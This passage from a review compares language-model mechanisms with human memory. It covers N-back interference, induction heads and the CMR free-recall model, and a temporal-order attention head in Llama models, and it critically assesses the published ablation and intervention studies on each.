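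To test the interference account, Gong weakened the model's information about which letters the distractors were while preserving its information about their positions. The differences between the average activations for the task's 20 letters span a 19-dimensional subspace that encodes letter identity. At every layer, Gong halved the component in this subspace for each earlier letter except the target.

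| Intervention | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter identity | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |

Weakening the distractors improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate hardly changed. Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back with weakened distractors (a d' of 3.38) than at 2-back without the intervention (2.42). The random-subspace control rules out the possibility that any edit of this size would have helped. Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' single-direction version of the intervention and found a gain of 0.11.

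A simple formula explains why removing distractors can help so much. Let S be the separation between matches and non-matches that a clean comparison would produce, and let b be the amount that the distractors add to it. Lures push non-matches towards "match", which makes b negative. Let σ_D be the spread that distractors add to the decision, and σ_z the spread from everything else. Removing a fraction α of the distractors' content then gives

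d' = (S + (1 − α)b) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²).

With the made-up values S = 2, b = −0.5, σ_D = 1 and σ_z = 0.5, d' is 1.34 when no distractor content is removed. It rises to 2.47 when half is removed, because the distractors then add less bias and less noise. Sharpening one head, by contrast, reduces only the distractor content that head brings in, and many heads bring in some. The formula also predicts that removing all distractor content works best. In the actual results, complete removal raised d' by 0.46, less than removing half did, and Gong's model does not explain why.

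The contrast between +0.05 and +0.60 is less decisive than it looks. Sharpening changed three heads and used no knowledge of the answer, while removing distractors changed every layer and required Gong to know which letter was the target, because the target had to be spared. Gong offers the removal only as a causal test, since nobody could use it to improve a model in practice. Weakening a lure should also help if the precision account is right, because a model that attends to a weakened T is less likely to report a false match. And sharpening a head that attends to copies of the current letter may only increase its attention to the lure.

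The misses are therefore better evidence against the precision account than the size of this contrast is. A more direct test for lures would shift the heads' attention from the lure to the target without changing any letters. If the model still output "match", imprecise attention could not be the cause of the error.

The interference appears to affect larger models as well as the smallest ones. Removing distractors helped more as the models grew, even though ablating the top heads hurt performance less. Still, Gong tested only letter N-back with artificial sequences. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that accuracy on a different kind of retrieval task fell steadily as interference increased, in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. This behavioural evidence suggests that interference is a more general problem for language models, but it does not establish that the mechanism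 is the one Gong found.

### Why one layer fails and two succeed

The precision account began with a one-layer transformer. Gong returned to that model to work out what limits it, and the explanation involves a little algebra.

The single head outputs a weighted average of letter vectors, and the model bases its decision on a weighted sum of the numbers in that average. Suppose that attention is perfectly precise and always divides itself between the current letter and the target in the same proportions. The decision score must then have the form

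f(current letter) + g(target letter).

With only two letters, A and B, the scores for matches, f(A) + g(A) and f(B) + g(B), must be high, and the scores for mismatches, f(A) + g(B) and f(B) + g(A), must be low. This is impossible because both pairs of scores add up to f(A) + f(B) + g(A) + g(B). Such a model therefore can't tell whether two letters are the same, however precisely it attends to the right place.

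The models can detect a match only if their attention weights change when the letters match. Gong tested this in trained one-layer models by fixing how their attention was split between the current letter and the target. Their d' fell to within 0.07 of zero at every N. Across 300 models, 50 for each N from 1 to 6, performance correlated at 0.62 with how much attention to the target differed between matches and non-matches. At 1-back, every model attended more to the target when it matched, but at 6-back only 18% did, and the rest attended less.

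Several predictions of the precision account failed even in the kind of model for which Gong and Zhang had proposed it. If poor separation of neighbouring positions caused the decline, the score gap between the correct position and its neighbours should shrink as N grows. Instead, it rose from 4.5 at 1-back to 6.7 at 5-back, then dropped to 3.6 at 6-back. Models with a larger gap should also make fewer lure errors, but the correlation was −0.03. Sharpening the trained attention made performance worse at every N from 1 to 5.

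Competition between positions for attention plays some part in one-layer models. When Gong replaced the softmax with a rule that doesn't force the weights to sum to one, performance rose and declined less as N increased. But a variant of the softmax designed to keep attention concentrated over long inputs did not have these effects.

A second layer removes the problem because the first layer can copy the letter from N positions back into the current position's residual stream. One vector then holds both letters, and the second layer can compare them directly. In two-layer models with learned position codes, d' stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N, whereas in the one-layer models it had fallen from 2.67 to 2.15.

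This depends on how the model encodes position. Under a scheme called ALiBi, a head's attention scores fall steadily with distance, so no single head can pick out exactly the second or third letter back. Two-layer models with ALiBi did badly at every N.

The pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers, which is ample depth for copying and comparing. Their attention suggests that they mostly search for the repeated letter instead and then estimate, badly, how far back it was. Their training may be the reason, since ordinary text probably gives a model far more practice at finding an earlier use of a word than at counting back exactly three items. That would also explain why a tiny transformer trained on the task can beat a pretrained model thousands of times its size.

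### A transformer trained to filter what it remembers

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on another human working-memory task. They asked whether it would learn something similar to the gates described in a theory of the brain, without anyone building them in. In that theory, circuits linking the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, act as gates. An input gate controls what enters working memory and under which label, and an output gate controls which stored item a person uses.

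The task had two memory registers. At each step the model received a symbol, the name of a register, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It had to output whether the symbol matched the one already in that register. If the instruction was to store, the new symbol then replaced the old one. A model with two layers and two attention heads per layer learned to do this perfectly.

To compute an attention score, a head multiplies a query vector from the current position by a key vector from each earlier position. Traylor and colleagues found that the keys worked like input gates. In the second layer, symbols marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and symbols marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When they patched a stored symbol's key so that it encoded "ignore", attention moved away from that symbol in every test case. The queries worked like output gates, and patching in the other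 register's name made the model look up that register's symbol.

Of 20 more models trained from different random starting points, five scored 100%, and three of those soon passed both patching tests every time. The other 15 scored at least 94%, but some passed a patching test only about half the time, so a model can do well on this task without clean gating.

The transformer's algorithm resembles the one in the brain theory: label an item when it arrives, then retrieve it by its label. But a symbol that the transformer ignores stays in its input, and later queries don't attend to it. Traylor and colleagues accept that this unlimited access to earlier input makes transformers poor models of how people process sequences. They also did not test more than two registers or unfamiliar symbols. The study adds to the evidence in the N-back debate that a small transformer can learn to select the right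 item when training requires it, but it gives no reason to think that pretrained models use the same gates.

### Interference in human memory

For more than fifty years, psychologists have argued about what limits working memory. Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, compared three explanations: memories decay with time, share a limited resource, or interfere with one another. They found decay untenable for verbal material and concluded that interference fits the evidence best, though it has difficulties of its own. The debate continues, but *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* notes that defenders of decay also accept interference, so the dispute is mainly about whether decay happens as well.

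Gong compares the language models' failure with a detailed version of the interference theory, a simulation called SOB-CS. *Modeling working memory* (Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2012) applies it to operation span and similar tasks, in which a distracting activity interrupts memorising. SOB-CS links a pattern for each item to a pattern for its position in the list, and adds all the links together in one matrix. The position patterns overlap, so a cue for one position also partly retrieves the items stored at others. During pauses, SOB-CS gradually removes distractors from the matrix, which accounts for the finding that people remember more when the distracting task leaves them some free time.

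In both the simulation and the language models, competing content causes trouble without any decay, and removing distractors helps. The language model's input always stays visible, but this weakens the comparison with people less than it might seem. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* attributes human limits to interference between bindings, such as the links between items and their positions. It cites evidence that tests of people's ability to form new bindings predict their reasoning very well, even when all the information stays in view.

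But the two kinds of interference arise at different steps. In SOB-CS, adding the links together distorts the memory of each item, so the information is already degraded before recall. In most of Gong's models, the distance of the repeated letter was almost perfectly decodable even when the model got the answer wrong. The interference occurred later, as the model formed its decision. Attributing both kinds of failure to interference therefore doesn't show that the algorithms match.

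The more useful idea for psychologists is that finding an item and using it are separate steps. Someone who wrongly presses "match" on a lure may have retrieved the wrong letter, or may have retrieved the right one and failed to act on it, and the response is the same either way. *Exploring the n-back task*, a review of research on people, similarly describes aTask in which a person has to overcome the feeling that a letter is familiar and use memory for order to decide whether it appeared in the right place. The pretrained models' search for a repeated letter looks rather like the familiarity part of that process, with the order information available but underused.

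No human experiment has yet tested whether people's lure errors arise in the same way. Brain imaging has come closest. According to *N-back task revisited*, researchers have linked the control of interference to several regions, with an important role for the right inferior frontal gyrus. But knowing which regions are active doesn't reveal which letter the person retrieved.

An experimenter could interrupt the task just after a lure error and ask the person which letter appeared N back. Frequent correct answers would suggest that people, like the models, had the information and failed to use it. But the question might prompt them to retrieve a letter they had not already retrieved. To rule this out, researchers would have to decode the letter from brain activity before the person responds.

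## Free recall and induction heads

In free recall, people choose which word to retrieve next, whereas in the N-back task the experimenter decides for them. The order in which they report the words is therefore evidence about how memory connects them. After recalling one word, people often recall the word that came next on the list. An induction head does something similar when it finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Some researchers have argued that the two share an algorithm, though their case is stronger for the models' attention than for the words the models predict.

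### The order in which people recall words

Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, reanalysed six large experiments in which people studied lists of 20 to 40 words and then recalled them in any order. People were about three times as likely to move to a word from an adjacent list position as to one from a remote position (temporal contiguity). They were also about twice as likely to step forward to the next word on the list as back to the previous one (forward asymmetry), and the forward steps were faster.

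Kahana measured both regularities with a conditional response probability (CRP) curve. The lag of a step is the list position of the new word minus the position of the word just recalled. For each lag, researchers now usually compute

CRP(lag) = steps made at that lag / steps at that lag that were possible.

Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E, F and someone recalls C, D, B, F. The lags are +1, −2 and +4. A lag of +1 was possible twice, from C to D and from D to E, but not from B, because the person had already recalled C. The person took it once, so CRP(+1) is 0.5. A lag of −1 was also possible twice, from C to B and from B to A, but the person never took it, so CRP(−1) is 0. Averaged over many lists, the curve is highest at lags of +1 and −1, falls as the lag grows in either direction, and is higher for forward lags than backward ones. Psychologists leave out lag 0, since it would mean repeating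 the word just recalled.

One explanation of contiguity is that people link words that are in a short-term store at the same time. Kahana tested a well-known model based on this idea, search of associative memory. Its links were equally strong in both directions, so it could not reproduce the asymmetry. It did much better after he made several changes, including giving forward and backward links separate strengths.

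Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, pointed to another difficulty. In their earlier experiment, people did 16 seconds of demanding arithmetic between words. That should have cleared a short-term store, and it did greatly weaken the usual advantage of the last words on the list. But contiguity survived, and the shape of its curve did not measurably change. Psychologists still discuss several possible sources of contiguity. *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* mentions direct links between words, links to a slowly changing context, and rehearsal, since people tend to rehearse neighbouring words together.

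### Recall from a drifting context

Howard and Kahana proposed that people link each word to a mental context that changes gradually as the list goes on. Recalling a word brings back the context in which the person studied it, and that context then cues other words from around the same moment. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, is a later and more general version of their theory. It represents the context at step i as a vector t_i, which changes according to

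t_i = ρt_(i−1) + βt_i^IN.

The term t_i^IN is the context that word i adds, and β sets its weight. The factor ρ shrinks the old context so that the combined vector still has length one.

This example uses the list A to F again. It assumes that the words are orthogonal, meaning that their vectors have nothing in common, and that each word adds only itself to the context during study. With β = 0.7, ρ is √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. Studying C puts 0.70 of C into the context. Studying D multiplies that amount by ρ, leaving 0.50, and studying E does the same, leaving 0.36.

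CMR links each word to the context as it stood just before the word appeared. D's context therefore contains 0.70 of C, E's contains 0.50 and F's contains 0.36. The contexts for A, B and C itself predate C, so they contain none of it.

Suppose someone recalls C, and the cue for the next word contains only C. Each word's support is the dot product of the cue and that word's context, which measures their overlap. D, E and F get 0.70, 0.50 and 0.36, while A and B get 0. This explains why people tend to move forward through the list, but not why they also move back.

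A person can step backward from C if recalling it also restores the context in which they studied it. That context contains B with a weight of 0.70, A with a weight of 0.50, and a remainder from before the list. Its overlap with another word's context is multiplied by 0.71 for each position between the two words' places in the list, in either direction, so it supports B and D equally.

| Cue after recalling C | A | B | D | E | F |
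|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C's studied context | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The mixed cue produces both regularities. Neighbours get more support than distant words, and D gets about twice as much as B. CMR then converts support into recall probabilities with a softmax or a similar rule, so D can be more or less than twice as likely to be recalled as B. The full model also carries over some context from earlier recalls, which the table omits.

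Other parameter values give very different behaviour. If β is 1, ρ is 0 and the context holds only the latest word. If the cue also contains no studied context, C supports only D, and CMR recalls the list in order, as an ideal induction head would.

### Two kinds of induction head

Suppose a prompt contains the tokens A B C D and later another B. A transformer can predict C after the second B in two ways, and both need a pair of attention heads in different layers. As in the gating study, a head scores an earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one.

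In K-composition, the earlier layer contains a previous-token head, which adds to each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of C then carries a tag meaning "after B". At the second B, the induction head attends to the position whose key has that tag and copies C.

Q-composition uses a duplicate-token head instead. At the second B, this head attends to the first B and copies its position, which is 2. The induction head builds its query from that number, attends to position 3 and copies the C there.

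The K-composition and Q-composition designs both raise the probability of C, so the output alone cannot show which one a model uses. Ablating the previous-token heads might show this, because it should break K-composition but not Q-composition.

### CMR rewritten as a transformer

The comparison with human recall began at a hackathon in 2023. In *Relating induction heads in Transformers to temporal context model*, Li rewrote Howard and Kahana's theory as a two-layer transformer with Q-composition. Li, credited as Li Ji-An on the later paper, then led a fuller study with Benna and colleagues for NeurIPS 2024. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* matched the parts of CMR to the parts of a transformer.

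| Step | Q-composition | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Mark where each word occurred | Position code | Context vector |
| Find the earlier copy of the current word and fetch its place | Duplicate-token head | Word-to-context links |
| Move to the following place | Query and key weights of the induction head | Adding the word to its studied context |
| Fetch the word stored there | Induction head | Context-to-word links |

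The match is closest for the links. CMR stores its word-to-context links in one matrix, which is a sum of products of each word's vector f_i and the context t_(i−1) that preceded it. Multiplying this matrix by the current word f gives

Σ (f_i · f) t_(i−1), summed over all studied words i.

The result is a weighted sum of stored contexts, where a context gets more weight if its word matches the current word. An attention head computes the same kind of sum, but normally applies a softmax to the matching scores first.

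The third row of the table is less obvious. A transformer with Q-composition has to turn "position 2" into "position 3", which its weights can learn to do. CMR, which has no numbered positions, moves its cue one place along the list by adding C to the context that preceded C. The result resembles the context that preceded D.

The similarity is real at the algorithmic level but limited. CMR has to work through the list in order because each context depends on the one before it. A transformer's position codes don't depend on one another like this, and it can process all the positions in its input at once. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper transformers might build up something like a drifting context in the residual stream, but they leave this for later research.

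The mapping also doesn't establish that trained models use Q-composition. Li tested whether they do by ablating five previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. The ablation generally changed the behaviour of the induction heads, and Li concluded that the method could not distinguish Q-composition from K-composition. If anything, the result points towards K-composition, which does not map onto CMR.

### How closely attention heads fit CMR

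Ji-An and colleagues then asked whether heads in pretrained models have human-like curves. Their prompt listed 100 common tokens in random order, then repeated the list. For each token in the second copy, they measured a head's attention scores to the positions around the token's first occurrence, from lag −5 to lag +5. The strongest induction head in GPT-2 small had its highest score at lag +1. Its scores were higher for near positions than for far ones, and for later positions than for earlier ones.

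To measure the resemblance, they fitted CMR's parameters to each head's curve. The remaining mean squared error, scaled by a variance, is the head's CMR distance. For comparison, they also fitted a Gaussian, or bell curve, with the same number of free parameters. Across 12 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the 20 strongest induction heads had a mean distance of 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the Gaussian. For the 200 strongest, the figures were 0.12 and 0.97.

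The CMR fits are good, but the Gaussian looks like a poor benchmark. If the variance in the formula is the variance across lags, a flat line through a head's average score would also have a distance of 1.0. A Gaussian with an adjustable baseline can always match a flat line, and it should fit a curve with one clear peak far better than a flat line does. A distance near 1.0 therefore suggests that something went wrong with the Gaussian fits.

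A low CMR distance is also weaker evidence of human-like recall than it seems, because CMR is flexible. It fitted one of GPT-2's duplicate-token heads well, although that head's curve peaked at lag 0, which psychologists do not plot for people.

The Pythia models come with saved copies from different stages of training, so Ji-An and colleagues could track how the curves developed. In the strongest induction heads, the fitted values of β rose over the first ten saved copies, while the models' prediction error fell sharply. The values ended in a range similar to people's, and β was higher at retrieval than at study. People who recall more words also tend to have sharper curves.

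Ji-An and colleagues suggest that a high β below 1 might be useful because, if the next word on the list was poorly stored, the cue still supports the word after it and recall can continue. This makes sense for human memory, which is noisy, but it's less clear why a transformer would need this fallback when every token remains in its input.

To test whether the heads matter for ordinary text, they ablated the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance and compared the effect with ablating as many heads at random. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss (its surprisal) at the 500th token of a passage minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over 2,000 passages of web text. A lower score means the model gains more from the extra context. In most models, ablating the CMR-like heads raised this score more than ablating random heads did, and the difference was especially large in GPT-2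 and Qwen-7B.

Ji-An and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. Other heads may compensate for the missing ones, the self-repair problem described earlier. Ablation also removes everything a head does, so the heads may matter for some reason other than their CMR-like curves. That reason could be induction itself, since heads that are strong at induction also tend to fit CMR well, and Olsson and colleagues had already linked induction heads to in-context learning. A better test would compare heads that are equally good at induction but fit CMR to different degrees.

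### What the models predict next

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) at Indiana University compared attention, which is only an intermediate step, with the models' outputs. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch and found that most attention heads developed some preference for the start of the list, its end, or positions near the repeated token.

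Mistry and colleagues looked more closely at heads whose attention near the repeated token peaked at lag +1. This choice guaranteed a forward peak but did not determine how far it would spread. The scores fell off gradually at positive lags only. For the models trained on Wikipedia text, they described the decline with the curve a·e^(−lag/τ), where τ is the number of tokens over which the scores shrink to about 37% of their value. For most heads, τ was between 2 and 4 tokens.

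To test the models' outputs, Mistry and colleagues gave them 500 different tokens in random order, then repeated one from the middle and recorded the probability the models assigned to each token on the list as the next one. Over the first 1,000 or so training steps, the probability at lag +1, the token that had originally followed the repeated one, rose about tenfold. This rise shows a preference for serial recall, which means repeating a list in its original order. Ablating the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, eliminated the preference, while ablating an equal number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. Despite the paper's title, Mistry and colleagues say that the differences from human experiments rule out direct parallels with human memory.

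Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, using base and instruction-tuned versions of four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged over 5,000 random orders so that associations between word meanings would largely cancel out. Both versions of Qwen and Gemma peaked narrowly at lag +1, as did instruction-tuned Mistral. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, so it tended to repeat the current word. Llama's curve was nearly flat, with a slight rise at +1.

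The table gives the probability that each base model assigned to the word at lag +1.

| Base model | Intact | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

These probabilities are low. Equal probability across the 500 words would be 0.2% each, so Qwen's peak is high only compared with its probabilities for the other words on the list.

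Ablating induction heads lowered the peak in every model that had one. Ablating random heads usually raised it, which may mean that some of the other heads normally suppress copying of the next word. The exception was base Gemma, where either kind of ablation nearly eliminated the peak. The Gemma result alone therefore doesn't show that the peak depends on induction heads in particular.

Bajaj and colleagues also tested serial recall directly, using prompts that showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy. The instruction-tuned Llama gave the correct next letter a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 after they ablated 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 after they ablated 50 random ones. Ablating 100 heads lowered it to 0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for random ones, presumably because so much damage disrupts the model in general.

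Llama's flat curve on the earlier test therefore did not come from an inability to retrieve the next item. One repeated word in a random list is weak evidence that the rest of the list will repeat, whereas the examples in the letter task make the repetition obvious.

### Why attention can look human when the output does not

A model can have attention scores that resemble a human recall curve and still predict little besides the next item, partly because the softmax turns modest differences between scores into large differences between attention weights. Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to the scores before the softmax. For example, a head might give scores of 10 at lag +1, 7 at lag +2 and 6 at lag −1. These scores slope away on both sides of the peak, much like a human curve. If these were the only three positions, the softmax would give them 94%, 5% and 2% of the attention.

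Li had noticed this difference in scale in the original report. In the strongest induction head of GPT-2 small, Li found a gap of 7.5 between the score at lag 0 and the scores at other lags, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1,800 between attention weights. In human recall, the ratios of probabilities are between 5 and 10, which correspond to gaps of only 1.6 to 2.3. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest, among other possibilities, that human memory has to serve many purposes besides predicting the next word.

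A head that attends to a token also doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to output it. That depends on what the head copies and what later layers do with the result. Li found a GPT-2 head that had a human-like curve but tended to lower the probability of the tokens it attended to. The model's output combines the effects of many heads, some of which may cancel out.

The two tasks are also scored differently. When a passage of text repeats, the correct prediction is the next word, so a language model in training gains nothing by assigning probability to the preceding word. A person doing free recall gets credit for any word on the list, in any order. The models also received no instruction to recall a list in the output tests, so those tests measured how the models continue text by default.

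### Whether this is episodic memory

Episodic memory is human memory for particular experiences, including when they happened. Free recall depends on it because people have to report the list after it is gone. A transformer still has the list in its input, as it did in the N-back task. A fair comparison therefore has to focus on how people and models retrieve items, and in particular on whether the models reinstate a context as people seem to.

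A system that retrieves contexts can also produce a list in order, so serial output alone does not rule out context retrieval. In *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*, Lohnas (2024) used one version of the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) to account for both tasks in the same group of people. For serial recall, the model was very likely to start from the first item, and it gave less weight to backward links and word meaning than for free recall.

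This flexibility also makes a forward peak poor evidence for context retrieval, because chaining from each word to the next would produce the same peak. The two accounts differ on backward steps. According to Bajaj and colleagues, the most likely step in people is +1, followed by −1, +2, −2 and +3. The models' outputs had no comparable rise at −1. A project page from Indiana University similarly concludes that people can recall what surrounded an event, while the models mostly continue forward from the cue.

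The contiguity effect also spans a much shorter distance in the models than in people. Human contiguity survives 16 seconds of arithmetic between words, while the effect in the GPT-2 heads faded within a few tokens. A similar test on a model could put sums between the words on the list. When a word from the list appears again, a simple induction head should raise the probability of the start of the sum that followed it. A model that retrieved something like a human context should also raise the probability of the neighbouring words on the list.

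On present evidence, "episodic memory" is too strong a name for what these studies found in transformers, and using it anthropomorphizes the models. The ablations support the narrower claim that induction heads help models retrieve items from their prompts in order. The next section covers the separate question of whether a model can also judge when something happened.

Ji-An and colleagues also suggest treating K-composition and Q-composition as alternative theories of human memory. They did not test this idea on people, but existing data already count against the simplest versions. If people only tagged each word with whatever came just before it, as in K-composition, they would have no reason to move backward through the list during recall. Doing arithmetic between the words should also keep them from getting from one word to the next, because each tag would then refer to a sum instead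 of the previous word.

Q-composition does somewhat better if the codes for neighbouring positions overlap, because a search for the next position would then also find others nearby. But if the overlap were equal in both directions, support would be symmetrical around lag +1, so the word at −1 would get as much support as the word at +3 and less than the word at +2. People choose the word at −1 more often than either. To explain this, a theory based on Q-composition would also need to support positions around the word just recalled, as CMR does by retrieving the context in which that word was studied.

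## Remembering the order of events in a novel

Knowing when something happened is part of episodic memory, but free recall tests it only indirectly. A more direct test is to remind someone of two past events and ask which came first. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave this test to readers of a detective novel and to two language models. They found that correct answers in each model depended largely on a single attention head. They suggest that this may also help explain how people remember order.

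### Two ways to tell which event came first

People may store a time signal with each event, then judge the order of two events by retrieving both signals and checking which is earlier. Under the temporal context reinstatement hypothesis, the drifting context in CMR could serve as this signal, because it changes steadily and returns when a person recalls an event.

The other possibility is that people work out the order from the events themselves. Someone who remembers a character's illness and funeral can infer that the illness came first, without remembering when she read about either.

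Friedman's *Memory for the time of past events* (1993) reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of people's memories of their own lives. He concluded that there is "no single, natural temporal code in human memory" and that people actively construct the order of their past. His *Time in autobiographical memory* (2004) again found no support for a uniform time tag. He thought people were best at placing events within familiar patterns, such as the parts of a year, but also had some information about the order of events and how long ago they happened.

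That last kind of information seems to fade. Friedman and Huttenlocher (1997), in *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, asked people about items from an American television programme, which had no common plot from which to infer their order. People could tell the broadcast times of items from the past one or two months apart, but mostly not those of older items.

When there is a plot, people use it to judge when events happened, even if it misleads them. *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time* (Procida, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments from the same group. In one, viewers saw a film without its final part and later placed its clips too early on a timeline, as if leaving room for an ending. In the other, the researchers showed the film in scrambled order and asked viewers when they had seen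 each clip. Viewers tended to misplace clips towards their position in the story.

These results make it unlikely that people rely on a time signal alone, but they don't show whether such a signal exists or how much it contributes.

### Readers and models on the same passages

Pink and colleagues used Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which is about 60,000 words long. They recruited readers through Goodreads, an online book community, and tested them within 30 days of finishing the novel. Each reader saw about ten pairs of 50-word passages and judged which passage in each pair came first. After excluding people who got more than one of four plot questions wrong, the researchers had 990 judgments from 97 readers.

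The researchers tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each model received the whole novel in its prompt, followed by two passages and the question. The researchers removed chapter numbers and dates from the text. They presented every pair in both orders so that a preference for answering "A" or "B" could not affect the score. They compared the models with the human readers on 296 pairs that both had judged.

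Both readers and models were more accurate when the passages were farther apart. Readers were near chance on passages close together, and both models reached at least 70% on passages far apart. The smaller model did not differ reliably from the readers at any distance. The larger model did better than the readers when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. However, there were only 990 human judgments spread over several distances, so a fairly large difference could have gone undetected.

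The readers' curve has roughly the shape that a noisy time signal would produce. Suppose that a person's memory of each passage's position is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ. For passages d words apart, the chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ gives the area under a normal curve up to that value. If σ is 25,000 words, the person will be right about 55% of the time at a distance of 4,000 words and 76% of the time at 25,000. An earlier report on the same project gives similar figures. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, found that readers became reliably better than chance beyond about 4,000 words, and were right 76% of the time beyond 25,000.

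Reasoning from the story would also produce a rising curve, because a passage from the opening and one from the solution are easier to order than two passages from the same conversation. In the earlier report, even models that had not received the book did slightly better than chance on pairs that were very far apart. We therefore can't distinguish the two explanations from the distance effect alone.

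To separate them, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences, shuffled the blocks to make four new versions, and tested the models on 600 new pairs from each. The sentences within a block still made sense together, but most of the plot was gone, and the correct answer now depended on the order in the shuffled text. Accuracy still rose with distance, and neither model did reliably worse than on the original. The models evidently don't need the plot to do this task. The result also makes it unlikely that they succeeded by memorising the published novel during training.

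### Finding the time signal in a model

If the models use a time signal, we should be able to find it. As a model reads, each attention head computes and stores a value vector for every token. This vector holds what the head will copy if a later token attends to that one. When a passage from the novel reappears in the question, the head outputs a weighted average of the stored vectors.

For each head, the researchers averaged the value vectors across a passage's first appearance, in the text. They also averaged the head's outputs across the passage's second appearance, in the question. They then looked for a direction along which these averages fell in the same order as the passages in the text.

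They found candidate directions with principal component analysis, which identifies the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. To avoid picking up anything about plot, they used a document of 60,000 random nouns. They then kept each direction fixed and tested it on a transcript from the House of Commons and the four shuffled novels, measuring how well it put the passages in order by

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

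This measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect ordering, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a complete reversal. Four passages form six pairs, so an ordering with one pair reversed scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A head's output could contain order information just because a head in an earlier layer had retrieved it. The researchers therefore looked for heads in which the same direction ordered both the stored vectors and the later outputs. One head stood out in each model, in layer 8 of the smaller and layer 14 of the larger. When a passage reappeared, these heads gave 64% and 39% of their attention, respectively, to its original location.

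The head seems to find the earlier copy of the passage and retrieve a value that reflects that copy's position in the text. (A duplicate-token head does much the same in Q-composition, one of the two designs for an induction head.) Later layers can then compare the values for the two passages, though Pink and colleagues did not trace how this happens.

The model probably learned the code during training, rather than getting it as a by-product of the position information that engineers build into transformers. Llama's scheme, rotary position encoding, makes attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. When the researchers switched it off and gave the smaller model random tokens, the order information became stronger. Its direction stayed similar to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A model with random weights had little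 order information with or without the scheme.

The code that Pink and colleagues call temporal tracks position in the text. Position and time are equivalent for a model, but a reader may put a book down for a week between chapters.

### Removing and amplifying the signal

The researchers next tested whether the models use this code. Let x be the head's output and w the time direction, with length one. They replaced x with

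x − (x · w)w,

which removes the component along w and leaves the rest unchanged. They did this in one head, and only where the two passages appeared in the question, so the model's reading of the novel was unaffected.

Accuracy fell by 10–15% in both models, leaving them near chance. Their average accuracy was already fairly low because many of the pairs were close together. The researchers tried the same operation on every head in the smaller model and found that only this one was necessary for high accuracy. They tested 180 heads in the larger model. Removing the corresponding direction from some other heads improved accuracy, which they interpret as a sign of interference.

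Multiplying the time code, the component along w, by 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. Multiplication cannot add information about order, so the model must have been underusing what the head had retrieved. The pretrained models in the N-back experiments had a similar weakness, but they barely used the information about distance, while the time code here clearly affects the answer.

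Pink and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two other models and on a task with four passages to put in order. In these tests they removed the head's whole contribution at the passages in the question.

| Model and task | Length of text | Score with the head | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, two passages | 8,000 tokens | 60% correct | 50% correct |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two passages | 8,000 tokens | 65% correct | 60% correct |
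| Llama 3.1 8B, four passages | 500 words | τ = 0.63 | τ = 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four passages | 25,000 words | τ = 0.31 | τ = 0.11 |

The last two rows suggest that the head matters most in long texts. When the text was only 500 words long, the model could still order the passages fairly well without the head, so other components must contribute. Pink and colleagues regard all four results as preliminary and studied only the two Llama models in depth.

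### Whether readers do the same

The evidence for a time code is strong in those two models but much weaker in people. The researchers predicted what kind of information they would find, located it using text without a plot, and changed the models' answers by altering it.

One problem, as with free recall, is that the model still has access to the text when it answers. The passages in the question match the novel word for word, so an attention head can look up the originals, while a reader has to recognise a passage they read days earlier. Pink and colleagues acknowledge that the models' access is "effectively lossless".

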